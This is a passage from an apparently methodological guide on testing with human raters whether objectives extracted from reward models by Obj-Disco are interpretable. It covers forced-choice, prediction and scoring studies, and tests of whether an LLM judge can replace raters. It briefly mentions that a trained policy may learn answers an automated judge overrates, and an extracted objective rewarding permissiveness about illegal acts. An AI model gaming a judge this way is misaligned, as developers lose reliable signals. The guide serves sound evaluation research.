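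The wording of the options can also give the answer away. Obj-Disco's proposer could use up to ten words for an objective, while the suggested length for distractors was three to eight. If the right option were often the longest, an alert worker might notice. Workers who were shown random examples also saw the options and scored at chance, which suggests that this was not a serious problem. A more direct check is to give a few raters the options without any trajectories and see whether they beat chance.

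A better test would mix distractors whose errors have different explanations. For "increase response detail", the options might include these:

| Distractor | Relation to the objective | What frequent choice of it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "Use a friendlier tone" | Unrelated | The trend is hard to see, or raters are not reading carefully |
| "Reduce response detail" | Opposite | Raters are confusing the order of the responses |
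| "Increase response length" | Near neighbour | The examples do not separate detail from length |

Real near neighbours are easy to find because an automated method produces many. They can come from Obj-Disco's rejected candidates or from its other runs on the same reward model. In the helpfulness case study, for example, different runs returned "Increase response length and verbosity", "Increase response informativeness and detail" and "Increase specificity and detail in responses".

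Harder distractors also require better examples, at least some of which have to contain answers that gain detail without getting longer. Otherwise, low accuracy would be the researcher's fault. The condensed and padded edits from the previous section would work.

### Matching the behaviour of a trained policy

In the second forced-choice study, participants compared responses without seeing any objectives. Chen and colleagues recruited 16 Mechanical Turk workers, who gave 480 judgements. Each question showed a prompt and a reference response from the originally aligned policy, which was trained on an open-source reward model. The worker then chose which of four anonymous responses to the same prompt best matched the reference in style, tone and content.

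Three of the four responses came from policies trained on objectives extracted by different methods: Obj-Disco, Zero-Shot and Iter-Filter. Zero-Shot asks a language model for a complete set of objectives at once. Iter-Filter generates many candidates, discards those that fail the same two automated checks that Obj-Disco uses, and repeats until enough are left. Unlike Obj-Disco, it doesn't choose the candidate that best explains the reward. The fourth came from the base model, which had no alignment training.

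| Source of the response | Share of choices | Choices out of 480 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on Obj-Disco's objectives | 35.6% | 171 |
| Policy trained on Zero-Shot's objectives | 27.1% | 130 |
| Base model | 20.6% | 99 |
| Policy trained on Iter-Filter's objectives | 16.7% | 80 |

Obj-Disco's lead over each alternative was statistically significant in Chen and colleagues' tests. This study is more informative than the identification study in one way, because the reference response depends on the real reward model. If Obj-Disco had extracted objectives unrelated to the reward, there would be little reason to expect the resulting policy to resemble the aligned policy more than the alternatives did.

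However, workers compared policies that had each trained on a full set of weighted objectives, as the automated judge applied them. A vote for the Obj-Disco policy therefore supports that combination and can't confirm any single objective. Testing one objective would again require retraining without it, this time to ask raters which of the two policies is closer to the reference. The prompts should be ones where the objective matters, so a test of "Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" would need questions about illegal or unethical acts.

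Chen and colleagues write that human evaluation corroborates their finding that Obj-Disco captures over 90% of reward behaviour. The matching study supports the claim that Obj-Disco does better than the alternatives, but its 35.6% share of the votes can't corroborate the 90% figure. That figure comes from Model-Fit, a ratio of average rewards, whereas a policy's share of the votes depends on the other policies in the comparison. Four policies that all imitated the aligned policy perfectly would each win about 25% of the votes, while an Obj-Disco policy that imitated it badly could win nearly all of them if the other three were worse.

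The workers' choices also leave much room for improvement. In 64.4% of judgements they judged some other response closest, and in about one in five they picked the untrained model. Some of this is unavoidable, since a language model that samples its words will give different answers to the same prompt. It is hard to say how much without knowing how often raters would recognise the aligned policy's own responses.

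A second response from the aligned policy would supply the missing comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters see a reference and two candidates, one of which always comes from the base model. They choose the other candidate 80% of the time when it is a second sample from the aligned policy, and 68% of the time when it comes from the Obj-Disco policy. Guessing would give 50%. The Obj-Disco policy has then covered $(68-50)/(80-50)$, or 60%, of the distance between chance and the aligned policy's own score. This would still measure resemblance rather than reward, but it would have a meaningful upper limit.

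It would also help to know why raters chose as they did. "Style, tone and content" covers almost everything about a response, and a tired worker might match only the length. The researcher could repeat the comparison on responses of similar length and see whether the ranking stays the same.

### Finding the intruder

Topic model researchers have used forced choice for longer. A topic model is a statistical method that sorts the words in a large collection of documents into themes. It doesn't name the themes, so the user sees only a list of prominent words for each and has to decide whether the words belong together.

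In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) introduced a task called word intrusion to test whether a topic's words belong together. They took the topic's five most probable words, added an intruder and shuffled the six. In their example, most people can spot "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". If the five words have nothing in common, people have to guess and are right about one time in six. A topic's score, called model precision, is the share of raters who find the intruder.

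The intruder had to be improbable in the topic under test, or it might have belonged there. It also had to be probable in some other topic, since otherwise people might have picked it out just for being a rare word. Distractors for extracted objectives should likewise be false of the examples but believable as objectives for some other reward model.

Eight Mechanical Turk workers answered each question. The results were surprising at the time because topic models that better predicted unseen text often had topics that people found less coherent. A model can therefore score well on automated fit yet be harder for people to understand, which is a reason not to rely on Model-Fit alone.

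One topic from *New York Times* articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic. Accuracy was therefore at most one in eight, which is below the guessing rate, so the guessing correction would give a negative share of known answers. But the workers' agreement on "taxis" shows that they weren't guessing, and the pattern of wrong answers was more useful than the score.

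An intrusion test would be useful before the identification task. The researcher shows a rater four trajectories that Obj-Disco selected for an objective and a fifth in which the judge's score for that objective stays flat, then asks which one doesn't belong. The rater doesn't see the phrase describing the objective. If raters can find the odd trajectory but can't match the set to its objective, the examples are fine and the phrase needs rewriting. If they can't find it, rewriting the phrase is unlikely to help.

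Later work has made the task stricter. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) asked philosophy undergraduates to find the intruder in topics drawn from 16,917 philosophy of science articles. They chose intruders that were about as frequent as the topic's own words, so that students could not identify them by frequency, and included easy questions to check that students were paying attention. The word intrusion results did not always agree with an automated measure of coherence. The study also suggests that, in specialised fields, researchers need to consider how close in meaning the intruder is to the topic's own words.

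Prouteau and colleagues added a task to detect pairs of topics that each make sense but are about the same thing. Students saw eight words and said whether they came from one topic or two. The researchers used the most similar pairs of topics and printed half of the words in bold, so that students could compare two groups without sorting the words first. This kind of test would also be useful for extracted objectives. A rater could see two columns of trajectories, one selected for "detail" and one for "length" (or, half of the time, both selected for "detail"), and say whether they show one trend or two. If raters can't tell, the two labels may describe the same behaviour.

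Asking people to rate how coherent a topic is takes less effort than a forced-choice test. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes the usual method, a rating on a three-point scale. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) reports that research from 2014 found a strong correlation between such ratings and word intrusion, so direct ratings of coherence are probably adequate for many purposes. Coherence depends on how a set of words strikes a reader, which makes a reader's impression close to the thing being measured. That reasoning doesn't carry over to judging what a model does with an input, and the evidence on ratings for that task is much less encouraging.

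### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. They used two classifiers, one that decided whether a film review was positive and one that decided whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses.

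In the forward test, a participant studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. The participant next saw the same 16 examples with explanations and answered the same questions again. In the counterfactual test, the participant saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, then predicted the output for the altered version. The participant did this first without an explanation of the original, then with one.

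Two features of the design stopped participants from scoring well without understanding the model. The explanations never covered the input being tested, because some explanations give away the model's output. The researchers also balanced the inputs so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. A participant who ignored the model and judged only whether each review was positive would therefore score 50%.

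Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods, and most made no clear difference to participants' predictions. LIME, which lists the features that matter most near a given input, raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points (± 8.8). A method that shows a similar known example raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points (± 8.6). The study made 20 comparisons by dividing the same data in two ways. Only these two results were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Participants also answered every question twice, and no group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for some of the gains. The margins are wide enough that a few of the other methods may have helped too, but the study gives little reason to assume that a sensible-looking explanation will improve people's predictions.

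Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not predict whether they answered correctly. For film reviews, a rise from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. An explanation that combined the other methods was among the highest rated in both domains but did not clearly improve predictions in either. Hase and Bansal note that they have not ruled out a relationship, but a researcher who wants to know whether an objective helps people predict a reward model should measure their predictions rather than rely on their ratings of the explanation.

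Other prediction studies have had mixed results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reviews several, including one in which highlighting parts of an image did not help people predict a model that answers questions about pictures, and another in which some explanations of text classifiers were useful. Some later tests have been less strict than Hase and Bansal's. In *InterroLang* (2023), six participants, four of whom had co-written the paper, saw explanations for the same input whose output they had to guess, and could ask for more before guessing. This may be how people actually use an explanation tool, but it makes the result harder to interpret because the explanations can reveal the output.

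### A prediction test for reward models

In the forced-choice test suggested in the previous section, raters read the extracted objectives and predict which of two responses scored higher. Unlike the identification study, this test has an answer key that comes from the reward model. No one appears to have published such a test of Obj-Disco's objectives, so the details below are a proposal based on the studies above.

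The test should use prompts that the extraction method never saw and leave out pairs of responses with almost equal scores. Under the usual training loss, a score gap of 0.1 corresponds to a 52% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, while a gap of 2 corresponds to 88%.

**Balancing agreements and disagreements.** The reward model described in the previous section disagreed with the human choice in 26% of the pairs in its own training dataset. On a random sample of those pairs, a rater could score about 74% without reading the objectives by always picking the response that people preferred. If the researcher instead took all 260 disagreements from 1,000 such pairs and 260 of the agreements, the same strategy would score 50%.

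An invented result shows why this matters:

| Raters | Correct where people and the reward model agree | Correct where they disagree | Balanced sample | Ordinary sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the objectives | 85% | 25% | 55% | 69.4% |
| With the objectives | 70% | 60% | 65% | 67.4% |

Raters learned a lot from the objectives about the cases where the reward model departs from human taste, but they also missed some easy questions, so the objectives look slightly harmful on the ordinary sample. A developer looking for misaligned objectives would care most about the pairs where the model and humans disagree, so the researcher should report those separately from the pairs where they agree.

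Raters who don't see the objectives should still see some scored pairs, as Hase and Bansal's participants did, because a developer can always look at a few examples. The test then measures what the objectives add to those examples. If the same raters answer before and after reading the objectives, a second group should answer twice without reading them, to show how much of any improvement comes from practice.

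Raters need to see the objectives' weights unless the pairs are chosen to make them unnecessary. In the set where "specificity and clarity" has a weight of 0.35 and "length and verbosity" has 0.27, suppose response A scores 0.2 higher on specificity and response B scores 0.5 higher on verbosity. The predicted advantage is 0.07 for A and 0.135 for B, so the objectives favor B. A rater who knew only that specificity mattered more might reasonably choose A and be wrong. Few people will do this arithmetic for every pair, so it is simpler to begin with pairs that differ mainly on one objective and test conflicts afterwards.

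Raters should have to answer every question. If they could skip pairs, an objective that applied to very few pairs might look excellent. Hase and Bansal made participants predict every output for this reason. An objective about illegal acts should still be tested on its own set of relevant prompts, because it would rarely make a difference on a random sample.

A counterfactual version would show participants a response and an edited copy, and ask whether the edit raises or lowers the score. This can reveal information missing from an objective. In one of Hase and Bansal's failure cases, the explanation attributed a positive prediction to the word "bittersweet". The edited review used "teary" instead, and participants could not tell from the explanation how removing "bittersweet" would affect the prediction. Similarly, "Increase response detail" implies that added detail earns reward, but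 not how much the reward falls when detail is removed.

Prediction can also separate similar objectives if the test includes pairs in which those objectives favour different answers. Suppose raters are given the objective "increase response detail" and the padded and condensed answers from the previous section. Raters who understand the objective will predict that the condensed answer scores higher, because it contains more facts. If the reward model scores the padded answer higher, these raters will be wrong because they understood the objective, and the researcher will learn that the objective is false.

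## Run a scoring test against the automated judge

In a scoring test, raters read an objective and score individual responses on how well they meet it. The researcher then compares these scores with the automated judge's for the same responses. A forced-choice test can show that people recognise an objective, but a scoring test shows whether they apply it as the judge does. If they apply it differently, the objective will mislead a developer who reads it, even if the judge's scores fit the reward well.

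### Obj-Disco's scoring study

Chen and colleagues recruited 15 Mechanical Turk workers for their third human study and collected 400 judgements. For each judgement, a worker saw an objective, a scoring rubric and some example responses, then scored a new response from 1 to 10. A score of 1 or 2 meant the response did not meet the objective, 5 or 6 meant it met the objective minimally, and 9 or 10 meant it met the objective strongly. One objective was "Increase specificity of qualifications and details", and under its rubric vague responses without concrete details got the lowest scores. Workers scored single responses rather than whole trajectories because the researchers thought trajectories would be too demanding.

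The workers' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.497 with the model's. This statistic runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The two sets of scores share about 25% of their variance (0.497² = 0.247). Chen and colleagues conclude that their automated check partially captures interpretability and has room for improvement, which seems fair. They also report that the correlation is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but this only makes it unlikely that the scores are unrelated. With 400 independent judgements, a correlation of 0.17 would also be significant at that level.

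The correlation of 0.497 is hard to interpret because the Obj-Disco paper doesn't report how well the workers agreed with each other, and noisy raters would lower the correlation even if the judge were perfect. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures human agreement first. Its nine annotators had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so a large disagreement between them and a judge would probably come from errors by the judge. The Obj-Disco paper also doesn't give results for each objective or make clear whether the model scores came from GPT-4o-mini alone or from the two-model panel used in the automated check.

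Two features of the task may have confused workers. The objectives describe changes, such as "increase specificity", but each worker scored a single response without an earlier version for comparison. The instructions also linked low scores to "severe issues" and described the highest scores as "excellent". If the objective were "Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", the most permissive response should get a 10, but a worker might reasonably hesitate to call it excellent.

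### Correlation and average gap

The paper's definition of interpretability uses the average absolute gap, but the human study reports a correlation. The two measures can give opposite results. In the invented examples below, 10 points on the raters' scale correspond to 1 on the paper's scale, so the permitted gap of 0.15 is 1.5 points.

| Judge's scores | Raters' scores | Correlation | Average gap | Within the permitted gap? |
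|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 2.0 points | No |
| 7, 8, 7, 8 | 8, 7, 8, 7 | −1.00 | 1.0 point | Yes |
| 6, 7, 7, 8 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | Undefined | 0.5 points | Yes |

In the first row, the raters are two points stricter than the judge but rank the responses identically. In the second, they rank them in the opposite order, yet the objective passes because all the scores are close together. In the third, a rater could give every response a 7 without reading any of them.

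The permitted gap is therefore easy to meet when responses barely differ on the objective. For example, if nearly every response is polite, almost any set of high scores will pass. One safeguard is to calculate the gap that a constant score would produce and report it next to the raters' gap. The test shows very little if the raters do no better than the constant.

The published correlation isn't enough to tell whether the workers met the 0.15 threshold. Suppose that their scores and the judge's had the same average and standard deviation, and that the differences between them were roughly normally distributed. With a correlation of 0.497, the average gap would be about 80% of the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 1.5 would give a gap of 1.2 points, which passes, and a standard deviation of 2.5 would give a gap of 2 points, which fails. Any difference between the two averages would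 widen the gap. Chen and colleagues could calculate the actual gap from the data they already have.

The definition also averages over checkpoints, which can hide a failure at the end of training. Gaps of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.35 at five checkpoints average 0.14, so the objective would pass even though people and the judge disagree badly about the final policy. The researcher should report the gap for each checkpoint, especially the last.

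The better measure depends on how the developer will use the scores. A constant offset matters if the developer wants to know whether a response meets an objective well or only minimally. It matters much less for training, because lowering every score by two points doesn't change which responses score highest. A test based on the absolute gap can therefore reject an objective that people and the judge apply in practically the same way.

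For extracted objectives, comparing score differences between responses to the same prompt would be more useful. A rater could score two answers from different checkpoints, in random order and without knowing which checkpoint was later. If the rater gives them 2 and 5 and the judge gives them 4 and 7, both score the second answer three points higher. The researcher can then report how often raters and the judge agree on which answer scores higher, and how closely the sizes of the differences match. Using differences removes a constant offset between raters and the judge, along with any tendency to score all answers to some prompts generously.

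The average signed difference is less informative than any of these measures because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, an automated judge's average score was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average. The paper rightly does not treat this as enough to show that the judge could replace a reviewer.

A good report gives several measures of agreement, because a single correlation would not show both how often the judge differs from experts and by how much. For a five-level score, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares an automated judge with the combined labels of five experts on 135 examples. They agreed exactly on 66.7% of examples and came within one level of each other on 98.5%, so only two examples had larger disagreements. The paper also reports a weighted kappa of 0.84,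 a chance-corrected measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Pairs of experts scored between 0.74 and 0.90 on the same measure. These figures show that the judge is often slightly off, rarely far off, and about as close to the experts as they are to each other.

### Pooling objectives

The correlation of 0.497 covers all the responses in the study, across all objectives. Pooling objectives can make agreement look better or worse than it is for any one of them.

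Suppose the judge gives two responses 8 and 9 for politeness and another two 2 and 3 for humour, while raters give the first pair 9 and 8 and the second pair 3 and 2. Raters and the judge rank the responses in opposite orders within each objective, so each correlation is −1. The pooled correlation is 0.95, because both give higher scores for politeness than for humour. The pooled correlation therefore gives almost no information about whether people apply either objective as the judge does.

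Pooling can also hide good agreement. Suppose the judge scores three responses 2, 4 and 6 on one objective, and raters give them 5, 7 and 9. On a second objective, the judge gives 5, 7 and 9, and raters give 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect within each objective but only about 0.08 across the pooled scores, because raters score three points higher than the judge on the first objective and three points lower on the second.

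*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) gives an example of results that differ between subgroups. LLM judges scored whether two database entries refer to the same thing. When the prompts included the correct label, the judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.779 to 0.867 on non-matching pairs, but only 0.228 to 0.412 on matching pairs. Part of the difference may be due to the limited range of human scores. The two annotators gave matching pairs an average of 9.8, so their scores for those pairs probably varied little.

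The same could happen with an extracted objective if most answers from late checkpoints score 9 or 10. Obj-Disco's raters should therefore see responses from both early and late checkpoints, and the researcher should report the spread of scores and the correlation for each objective. If an objective has too few responses for a useful estimate, it is better to say so than to rely on the more precise estimates for other objectives.

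### Testing the phrase without its rubric

Workers in the Obj-Disco study saw a rubric and examples along with each objective, so the correlation measures how well they applied all three together. This makes the comparison with the judge fair, since the judge sees the same kind of material. But a developer reading a list of extracted objectives may see only the phrases, without the rubric or examples.

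The rubric can change what an objective's phrase means. When Obj-Disco has no rubric for a new objective, a language model first writes poor, average and excellent example answers to a prompt from the dataset. A language model then writes a rubric from the objective and these examples, under instructions to match how the scores rise from poor to excellent. If the objective is "increase response detail" and the excellent example is much longer than the poor one, the rubric may reward length. The judge is instructed to follow the objective, rubric and examples strictly and disregard everything else. Raters who follow the same rubric will then agree with the judge, although they would have scored facts rather than length if they had seen only the phrase.

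Randomly assigning raters to three groups, each shown different materials, would separate these effects. The first group would see only the phrase, the second would see the phrase and rubric, and the third would see the phrase, rubric and examples. All three groups would score the same responses.

| Materials shown | Average gap from the judge (invented) |
|---|---|
| Phrase only | 0.26 |
| Phrase and rubric | 0.14 |
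| Phrase, rubric and examples | 0.12 |

These results would mean that the judge's use of the objective is easy enough to follow but the phrase summarizes it poorly. The researcher could rewrite the phrase to include what the rubric added, then test it on new raters. If the gap stayed large in all three groups, a better phrase would probably not be enough, and the judge might be scoring inconsistently. A rubric can also make raters agree more with each other without making them right, so closer agreement with the judge is not by itself a reason to trust the rubric.

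People could also write their own rubrics from the phrase before seeing the machine-written one. If most of them define "detail" as the number of relevant facts but the machine-written rubric mentions long explanations, the researcher has found the problem before collecting any scores.

### The automated stand-in for human scores

The panel that stands in for human raters during a run averages the scores of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. By default, GPT-4o-mini also produces the scores that the panel is meant to check.

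This makes the check weaker than the threshold of 0.15 suggests. Let $a$ be GPT-4o-mini's score for a response and $b$ be GPT-4.1-nano's. If GPT-4o-mini gives the same score both times, the gap is

$$\left|a - \frac{a+b}{2}\right| = \frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

An average gap of 0.15 therefore allows the two models to differ by an average of 0.30, or about three points on a ten-point scale. This figure is calculated from the published settings rather than measured by Chen and colleagues. The relationship won't be exact in practice, because GPT-4o-mini may give slightly different scores when asked twice.

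A difference of three points is large. If GPT-4o-mini gave every response a 7 and GPT-4.1-nano gave every response a 4, the objective would be exactly at the limit. On the human raters' scale, 7 means that a response mostly meets the objective and 4 means that it partially fails to. Few people would say that two raters who differed this much had understood a phrase in the same way.

The simplest improvement is to leave the scoring model out of the panel. The same threshold would allow an average difference of 0.15 if GPT-4.1-nano were the only evaluator. Using several models from different developers would be better still, since models from one company may tend toward similar interpretations.

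However, even an independent panel might agree for reasons that have little to do with how people understand the phrase. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares three automated judges with three human annotators who scored the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement with each other was 0.41 and the humans' was 0.09. Each judge's correlation with the average human score was only between 0.16 and 0.33, but we should expect low correlations because the humans barely agreed, which makes their average a poor standard. Still, the judges clearly shared a way of scoring that the humans did not, and a panel of such judges would have passed an objective that people could not apply consistently.

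### High match rates and moderate correlations

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of interpretability output, found much closer agreement between people and a model. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a language model's internal activity, and a language model described each resulting feature from 15 texts that activated it. GPT-5-mini then read the description and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. The feature's interpretability score was the share of correct predictions.

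Three annotators repeated the process for 30 features, making 450 yes-or-no predictions each. Their results were as follows.

| Annotator | Predictions matching GPT-5-mini's | Correlation between human- and model-derived scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 96.7% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 0.86 |
| Average | 97.3% | 0.74 |

The match rate compares individual predictions, while the correlation compares the feature scores calculated from them. The first annotator disagreed with GPT-5-mini on about 10 of 450 predictions, and the second on about 15. But each feature's score is based on only 15 predictions, so a single disagreement can change it by almost seven percentage points. The average score was about 92% for the two types of autoencoder in the user study. If most features score close to this average, a few disagreements are enough to change their order and lower the correlation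 considerably.

The match rate is therefore good evidence that GPT-5-mini can stand in for these annotators on individual predictions. The correlation is a reason for more caution about using the model to decide which of two features is more interpretable, particularly when their scores are close. Reporting only one of these numbers would give an incomplete picture.

The high match rate also doesn't mean the predictions were correct. If an annotator and GPT-5-mini were each right 92% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, they would match on about 85% of predictions. They matched on far more, which suggests they often made the same mistakes. They could be expected to share some, since people and models can both miss an odd pattern that the first 15 texts did not reveal.

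The results are hard to compare directly with Obj-Disco's 0.497 because deciding whether a text mentions round shapes is easier than scoring its specificity from 1 to 10. The annotators also wrote their own descriptions of the features before making predictions, so Jin and colleagues compared people and models on the whole task. This makes the close match more impressive, but the comparison doesn't test whether people can use a model's description. For an extracted objective, raters should work from the machine-written phrase, because that is what a developer will read.

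### When a judge can replace raters

A good standard for replacing people with an automated judge is whether it agrees with people about as well as another person would. No fixed correlation or gap can serve as the standard, because people disagree more on some objectives than on others. An average gap of 0.15 would be excellent for an objective on which people typically differ by 0.25, but poor for one on which they differ by 0.05.

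*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) makes an informal comparison of this kind. Six annotators each used a rubric to decide whether 30 responses showed a particular violation. They agreed with the automated judge 86.7% of the time (0.71 when corrected for chance) and with each other 88.9% of the time (0.76). The judge therefore agreed with the annotators almost as often as they agreed with each other, but the comparison doesn't establish how small the difference has to be before the judge can reasonably replace them.

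*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a formal rule for testing an automated judge. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. The researcher leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the judge or the omitted annotator agrees more closely with the remaining annotators.

Suppose three raters give a response 6, 7 and 9, and the judge gives it 7. With the third rater left out, the remaining scores are 6 and 7. The judge's 7 is closer to them than the missing rater's 9, so the judge wins. With the second rater left out, the judge and the missing rater both gave a 7, so the result is a tie and counts for both. The test measures closeness with the root mean squared error, which penalises large differences more heavily than small ones.

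For rater $j$, let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that rater if the data show, at the chosen level of significance, that

$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ is there because an automated judge is cheaper than a person. Later studies that apply the test set $\varepsilon$ to 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The researcher repeats the comparison for every rater, corrects for multiple tests, and accepts the judge if it beats at least half of the raters.

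A judge can fail because the study is too small. Suppose the judge does at least as well as a rater on 62% of 100 responses, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 66%. The judge is four points behind, which is within an allowance of 15, but the result is too uncertain to pass (p ≈ 0.10). The same percentages on 300 responses would be significant before the correction for multiple tests. Failing therefore doesn't prove that the judge is worse than people, and because of the allowance, a judge can pass even if it is somewhat worse.

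The test is already in use for interpretability output. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses it to check two automated judges of neuron descriptions, with three graduate students labelling 50 items for each task. The judge beat all three students at comparing two descriptions. It beat two of the three at assessing how complete a description was, which was still enough to pass. A researcher could run a study of this size for a single extracted objective without great expense.

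One practical difficulty is that the test needs the same people to score every item, whereas crowdworkers often complete a few items and leave. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose a version that needs at least three human ratings per item but doesn't need to know who gave them. It repeatedly resamples the items, replaces one human rating per item with the judge's, and measures how much agreement within the panel changes. The permitted loss is

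$$\varepsilon = c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1 - R_h)$$

Here $R_h$ is the agreement among the human ratings, $k$ is the number of ratings per item in the panel, and $k_c$ is the panel size for which the researcher chose the constant $c$. With the default $c$ of 0.1 and $k = k_c$, human agreement of 0.50 gives a permitted loss of 0.05. The judge passes if the loss stays below the permitted amount in at least 95% of the resamples.

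About 100 items are often enough for this version, but Omar and colleagues recommend it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgement for the judge to preserve. In their experiments with 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompting, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompting technique. The outcome depended heavily on the dataset, so a judge that passes for verbosity may not pass for permissiveness.

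Testing a list of three objectives this way would require 900 scores, with three ratings for each of 100 responses per objective. That is more than twice the size of the Obj-Disco scoring study, and another run may return a different list. A sensible compromise is to test a range of objectives in advance, including unpleasant ones, and collect new human scores when an objective is important enough to act on. The researcher should test the same model that scores the objective, with the same prompt and rubric. If that model passes, its scores are about as close to people's as another person's would be, a more meaningful standard of interpretability than a fixed gap of 0.15.

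The test responses should also resemble those the judge will score. In *BenGER*, a judge passed the alternative annotator test against an expert's scores on legal answers written by people but failed it on answers written by language models. The sample of reviewers was too small to establish the difference firmly, but the result is a reason to test an Obj-Disco judge on the policy's own responses. If a new policy is then trained on the judge's scores, the researcher should repeat the test on that policy's responses, because the policy may have learned to give answers that the judge overrates.

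Finally, neither replacement test can detect an error that the raters and the judge share. If both score longer answers as more detailed just because they are longer, the judge will pass easily. To catch this, the researcher can include pairs with a known answer, such as the padded and condensed responses described earlier, and check whether both the raters and the judge wrongly score the padded response higher for detail.

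## Choose the raters and write their instructions

Raters may disagree about an objective because its wording is vague, but also because only some of them know the subject, they read the scale differently, or they are tired. A researcher can attribute disagreement to the wording only after limiting these other causes. High agreement can also mislead, since raters who share a misunderstanding or copy their answers from the same chatbot will agree closely.

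### Crowd workers, experts and authors

Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for an objective about politeness, because most adults can judge which of two answers is more polite. Other objectives need knowledge that few crowd workers have. For example, Obj-Disco extracted "increase factual accuracy and correctness of information" from one open-source reward model, and Chen and colleagues found objectives about legal reasoning and about recommending ingredients in a dataset of preferences covering many subjects.

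A rater's expertise can change a score even when the objective doesn't mention accuracy. In the trajectory about methane-producing microbes, which illustrates "Provide more concrete examples and details", the second answer gives methanotrophs, which consume methane, as examples. Some species names in the fourth answer don't appear to be real. A crowd worker would probably count all of these as concrete examples, but a microbiologist might not. Both readings fit the phrase, so the researcher should state in the instructions whether false details count.

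The best raters for finding out how people understand a list of objectives are people like its intended users, who are usually developers. Subject experts should also take part when an objective depends on facts.

The researchers who developed the method are usually the least suitable raters, although they are the most convenient. They have a stake in the result. They have also read hundreds of extracted objectives and know what "specificity" tends to mean in them, so their agreement with each other is weak evidence of how a newcomer would read the word.

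Having three crowd workers and three developers score the same 50 responses with the same instructions can show how much the choice of raters matters for a particular objective. If the developers agree with each other and the crowd workers don't, the instructions probably assume knowledge that the crowd workers lack. If each group agrees internally but the two groups differ, the objective's wording probably means different things to them.

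### Three ways of rating features

Researchers who rate sparse-autoencoder features face the same choices. A feature is a direction in a language model's internal activity that the autoencoder has learned to activate for only some inputs, such as text about pets. Raters read passages that activate a feature and decide whether the passages share something. Three studies from 2024 organised this task very differently.

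*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a new type of autoencoder produced features as interpretable as those of the standard type. Expert raters saw features from both types in random order, without knowing which type each came from. For each feature, they wrote an explanation if they could find one, then answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it was interpretable. Five raters judged 150 features from one language model, and seven judged 192 from another.

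Each rater judged the same number of features of both types from every layer and part of the model. The researchers compared the two types within each rater's answers. A strict rater says "No" to most features of both types, so strictness largely cancels out. With "No" counted as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, the new type scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasonably conclude that the new features are at least comparable and may be better.

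However, the design can't measure agreement between raters. Five raters, 15 combinations of layer and model part, and two types of autoencoder make 150 judgements of 150 features, so each feature had only one rater. This was an efficient way to compare two methods because it covered as many features as possible, but it would be a poor way to test three extracted objectives, where the researcher needs to know whether people understand each one.

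Having raters judge some of the same features only slightly reduces the number a study can cover. Suppose five raters have time for 30 judgements each. If all five judge the same six features, and each judges 24 others that no one else does, the study still covers 126 features, and six of them have five independent ratings.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), two of the paper's authors together inspected 30 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. They set a high standard, which included looking for a clear pattern in all of the 20 passages that activated a feature most strongly and in passages that activated it less. They called between 60% and 97% of features interpretable, depending on the autoencoder.

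Because the two authors rated together, we can't measure how often they would have agreed independently. One of them may have persuaded the other, or they may have agreed from the start. The published confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty. For an autoencoder where 80% of sampled features were rated interpretable, the interval runs from 61% to 92%, but it only accounts for the small sample of 30 features. If a third person had rejected four of the 24 features that the authors accepted, the figure would have been 67% on the same sample. Kissane and colleagues say they expect errors in both directions.

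Discussion can still improve judgements, since one rater may notice a pattern that the other missed. Raters should first answer separately and save their answers, then discuss them and record any changes. The researcher can measure agreement on the original answers and use the revised ones as the final labels.

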